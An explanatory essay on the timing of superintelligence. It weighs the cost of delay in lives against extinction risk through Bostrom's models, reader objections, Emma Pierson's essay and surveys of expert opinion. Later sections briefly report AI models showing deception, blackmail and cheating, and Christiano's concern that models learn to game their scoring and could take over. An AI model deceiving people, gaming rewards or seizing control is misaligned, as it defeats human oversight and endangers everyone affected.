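In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how many people could live happily if humanity settled the nearby galaxies. By his lower estimate, each second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential lives. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though so large a loss seems to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny share of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. For someone who wants the greatest total happiness and counts future people equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

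The conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom acknowledged that anyone who cares only about effects on existing people, a position philosophers call a person-affecting view, would have to modify it.

It also assumes that a disaster would leave the galaxies empty. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that AI systems that replaced humanity could settle the galaxies themselves. Their takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical waste. This objection works only if the AIs' existence would have value, and nobody knows whether it would.

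### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

Now count only the people alive today, of whom there are about 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would prevent 50 million deaths a year, a year's delay costs 50 million lives. Cutting the chance of human extinction by an amount Δ saves, on average, 8.2 billion × Δ lives. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if

Δ > 50 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.61 percentage points

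This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because AI can prevent those deaths only if it doesn't kill everyone first. Multiplying 0.61 by the chance that humanity survives corrects for that. At the 10% risk that some AI researchers described to Jasmine Sun, the threshold is 0.55 points, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about an eighteenth of the risk. If the risk is only 1%, the delay would have to remove about 60% of it.

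The table shows how the uncorrected threshold changes with other assumptions.

| What we assume | How much a year's delay must cut the risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| AI prevents 50 million deaths a year from the start | 0.61 points |
| Cures build up evenly over 20 years, and we count only the first ten | 0.29 points |
| We count years of life, with normal lifespans | 0.23 points |
| We count years of life, and AI lets every survivor live about 1,400 years | 0.61 points |
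| Extinction also costs the lives of 82 billion future people | 0.06 points |
| Future people could fill the nearby galaxies (Bostrom, 2003) | 0.0000001 points |

The slow arrival of cures reduces the harm from a delay less than it seems to. In the second row, a year's delay leads to about 24 million more deaths in the first ten years, but it pushes the whole schedule back, so the total eventually reaches the full 50 million. The total stays below that only if something else, such as ordinary research, would have produced the cures in the meantime.

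The third row assumes that preventing a death gives someone 15 more years on average, since most people who die are old, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. If AI also stopped ageing, a death and extinction would each take the same very long future from a person, and the threshold would return to 0.61. Lengthening that future wouldn't raise the threshold further.

Counting future people lowers the threshold sharply, but other dangers stop it from falling to zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other catastrophes that could strike while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. If those other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1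 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people we count.

Nobody has measured how much safer a year's delay would make AI. If companies spent the year stockpiling chips and did no safety research, the delay might not make AI any safer.

### Bostrom's second answer

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone alive will eventually die, and he rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

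His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

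which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits are not his recommendation, because people can also wait for AI to become safer. In his next model, waiting increases life expectancy as long as

*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) > *m*₀ − *m*₁

Here *p* is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *r* is roughly the share of that risk that safety research removes each year. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. As research lowers *p*, the left side shrinks, and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal. If the risk is low, or if research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

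Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40 to match an average of 40 years left to live. But most people die old, and the actual death rate is only about 1 in 130 a year (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people). His model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. The last column of the table applies his formula to the actual death rate.

| Risk at the start | Share of the risk removed each year | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait at today's death rate |
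|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age, which would shorten the 20-year wait by two or three years and the other waits by less. Even so, the correction changes the advice in the fourth row from a brief pause to a wait of about a decade. For anyone who thinks the risk is small or that safety research is making no progress, the model's advice is still to launch.

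Bostrom adds that people may care less about years in the distant future, which usually favours waiting longer. They may also expect life after superintelligence to be much better, which favours launching sooner. He argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor also favours an earlier launch, because they have more to gain from it and less to lose.

His practical advice is to build AGI quickly, then pause before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that, before progress slows. Under those assumptions, the best pause often lasts between four and sixteen months. The advice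 depends on that early burst of progress, for which he has a plausible argument but no measurements.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Readers on the forum LessWrong argued over *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in the comments below it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of living forever. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves; for example, they want their children to be happy and they don't want the world to end.

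Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. One defender of the paper made a similar point about ordinary people, citing falling birth rates and the world's weak response to climate change.

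Even a modest concern for future generations changes the answer, though. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

The model also treats death as the worst outcome. But one reader worried that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that life extension would make this worse.

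The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that launching superintelligence should at least require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A heart patient who chooses to have an operation accepts the risk for himself, but whoever launches superintelligence accepts it for everyone. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

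### A patient who would rather wait

According to Bostrom, people in poor health should generally want superintelligence sooner. Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has a strong personal reason to want a cure for cancer soon, but she hopes for a delay. She explained why in a June 2026 Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*.

At 20, Pierson learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time she met Amodei, who was then doing cancer research at Stanford. He advised her on entering the field and helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her PhD. She is now 35, and surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the essay. By 40, carriers of her mutation face a one in four risk of breast cancer, which her mother had at 45.

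Pierson doesn't think AI is likely to cure cancer soon enough for her to bet her life on it. Her reasons are similar to those of the doctors and scientists quoted earlier, and she adds that nobody can experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Her PhD students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe an idea in plain English and let AI do the rest.

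If curing cancer were the only effect of more powerful AI, she would welcome it. But she thinks its other effects are arriving faster than institutions can deal with them. Her example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The company feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. A couple of days later, the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. Anthropic said the biology limits were temporary, but while they lasted, its newest model was less useful for cancer research than older, weaker ones.

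The Fable 5 episode raises a practical problem for the argument from delay, which assumes that patients benefit as soon as a more capable model exists. Scientists can't freely use a model that is too dangerous to release, so time spent making it safe may bring cures sooner. A company could give trusted laboratories access before the public, but it would still need a reliable way to decide which ones to trust.

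Pierson's essay doesn't refute Bostrom's model. Someone who expects few cures from AI in the next decade loses little by waiting, and under the model she should wait too. A patient with the same mutation who believed Amodei's forecast could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

### Could narrower tools bring the cures?

How much is lost by waiting also depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Javorsky wants to put money into specialised AI tools, basic science and better routes from the laboratory to the clinic. Her examples of such tools include systems that read mammograms, predict whether a drug is toxic, or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she objected to telling patients to wait for a "genie" when other work could help them now.

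She compared the more than $540 billion that companies were expected to invest in superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion, a ratio of 75 to 1. But investors fund data centres because they expect to profit from many products, and most of that money wouldn't go to cancer research if construction stopped. A government could more easily tax some of it or spend more on research.

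The best argument against relying on narrow tools is that someone has to know what to build. Scientists knew this for protein folding, but for Alzheimer's disease or ageing they may not even know what to measure yet. Progress might depend on connecting a clue in immunology to one in genetics, proposing a new cause and designing an experiment to test it, which is the work of a general scientist. General models also produced this year's results in mathematics, and Microsoft's diagnostic system runs on them.

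But waiting doesn't require giving up the general models that already exist. Pierson's students use them, and scientists could spend years combining them with specialised tools before exhausting what they can do. People disagree about whether the remaining diseases need something far more capable, and nobody can know until scientists have tried this combination properly.

The alternative could help a great deal even if it only partly worked. If existing AI and ordinary research would prevent half of the 50 million deaths on the same schedule, a year's delay in superintelligence would lead to 25 million deaths rather than 50 million, and the threshold would fall from 0.61 to 0.30 points.

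Bostrom's own model supports this conclusion. He considers what happens if death rates fall to the level he assumes for after superintelligence, but before anyone launches it. In one of his scenarios with a 50% initial risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He thinks death rates are unlikely to fall that far quickly, because new treatments have to pass through trials and then reach patients around the world. That is fair, but trials would also slow the cures that superintelligence produced.

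### Agreement about power, disagreement about risk

People who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it often describe much the same system. Amodei, who expects the AI he calls a "country of geniuses" to cure most diseases, asks readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to imagine it as 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He also worries that terrorists could use the AI to cause mass destruction, that a dictator or company could use it to seize power, and that it could put huge numbers of people out of work.

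Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. He describes training an AI as closer to growing something than building it, and notes that models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. But he rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek control, because he has seen many tidy theories about AI turn out to be wrong. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If all of that risk were extinction, a one-year delay that removed only a fiftieth of it would be nearly justified under the simple calculation.

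Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, is more worried. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat the scoring. Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive within those same three years, so the two men disagree mainly about whether people can control it.

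A takeover might not kill everyone. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. The threshold calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything, as well as smaller harms. Demsas, writing in The Argument, is less convinced that AI could cause extinction, but thinks its potential damage to work and education is reason enough to demand large benefits in return.

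Researchers divide in a similar way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One cluster saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off and tended to want AGI sooner. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and put more weight on caution. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough.

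Few people who favour waiting want humanity to wait forever. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, said so in a reply quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. He accepted that humanity might be too cautious and miss the benefits, but thought it much more likely to be too reckless. Bostrom thinks that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

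The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist. The accompanying text says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so people can support the ban and still want the cures. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults said either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe or that nobody should ever build it.

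Amodei prefers limited rules for now, with stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appears. He thinks stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is unworkable because other companies would continue, and authoritarian countries would continue even if democracies stopped. In practice, this leaves the pace mostly up to the companies and the competition between them.

A binding international agreement would answer his objection if inspectors could enforce it, but Bostrom fears that such a ban might never end or might require a dangerous amount of surveillance. He prefers that the leading company pause on its own and use up its lead on safety work. However, he estimates the current lead at only a few months, which may be too short for even the brief pause he recommends.
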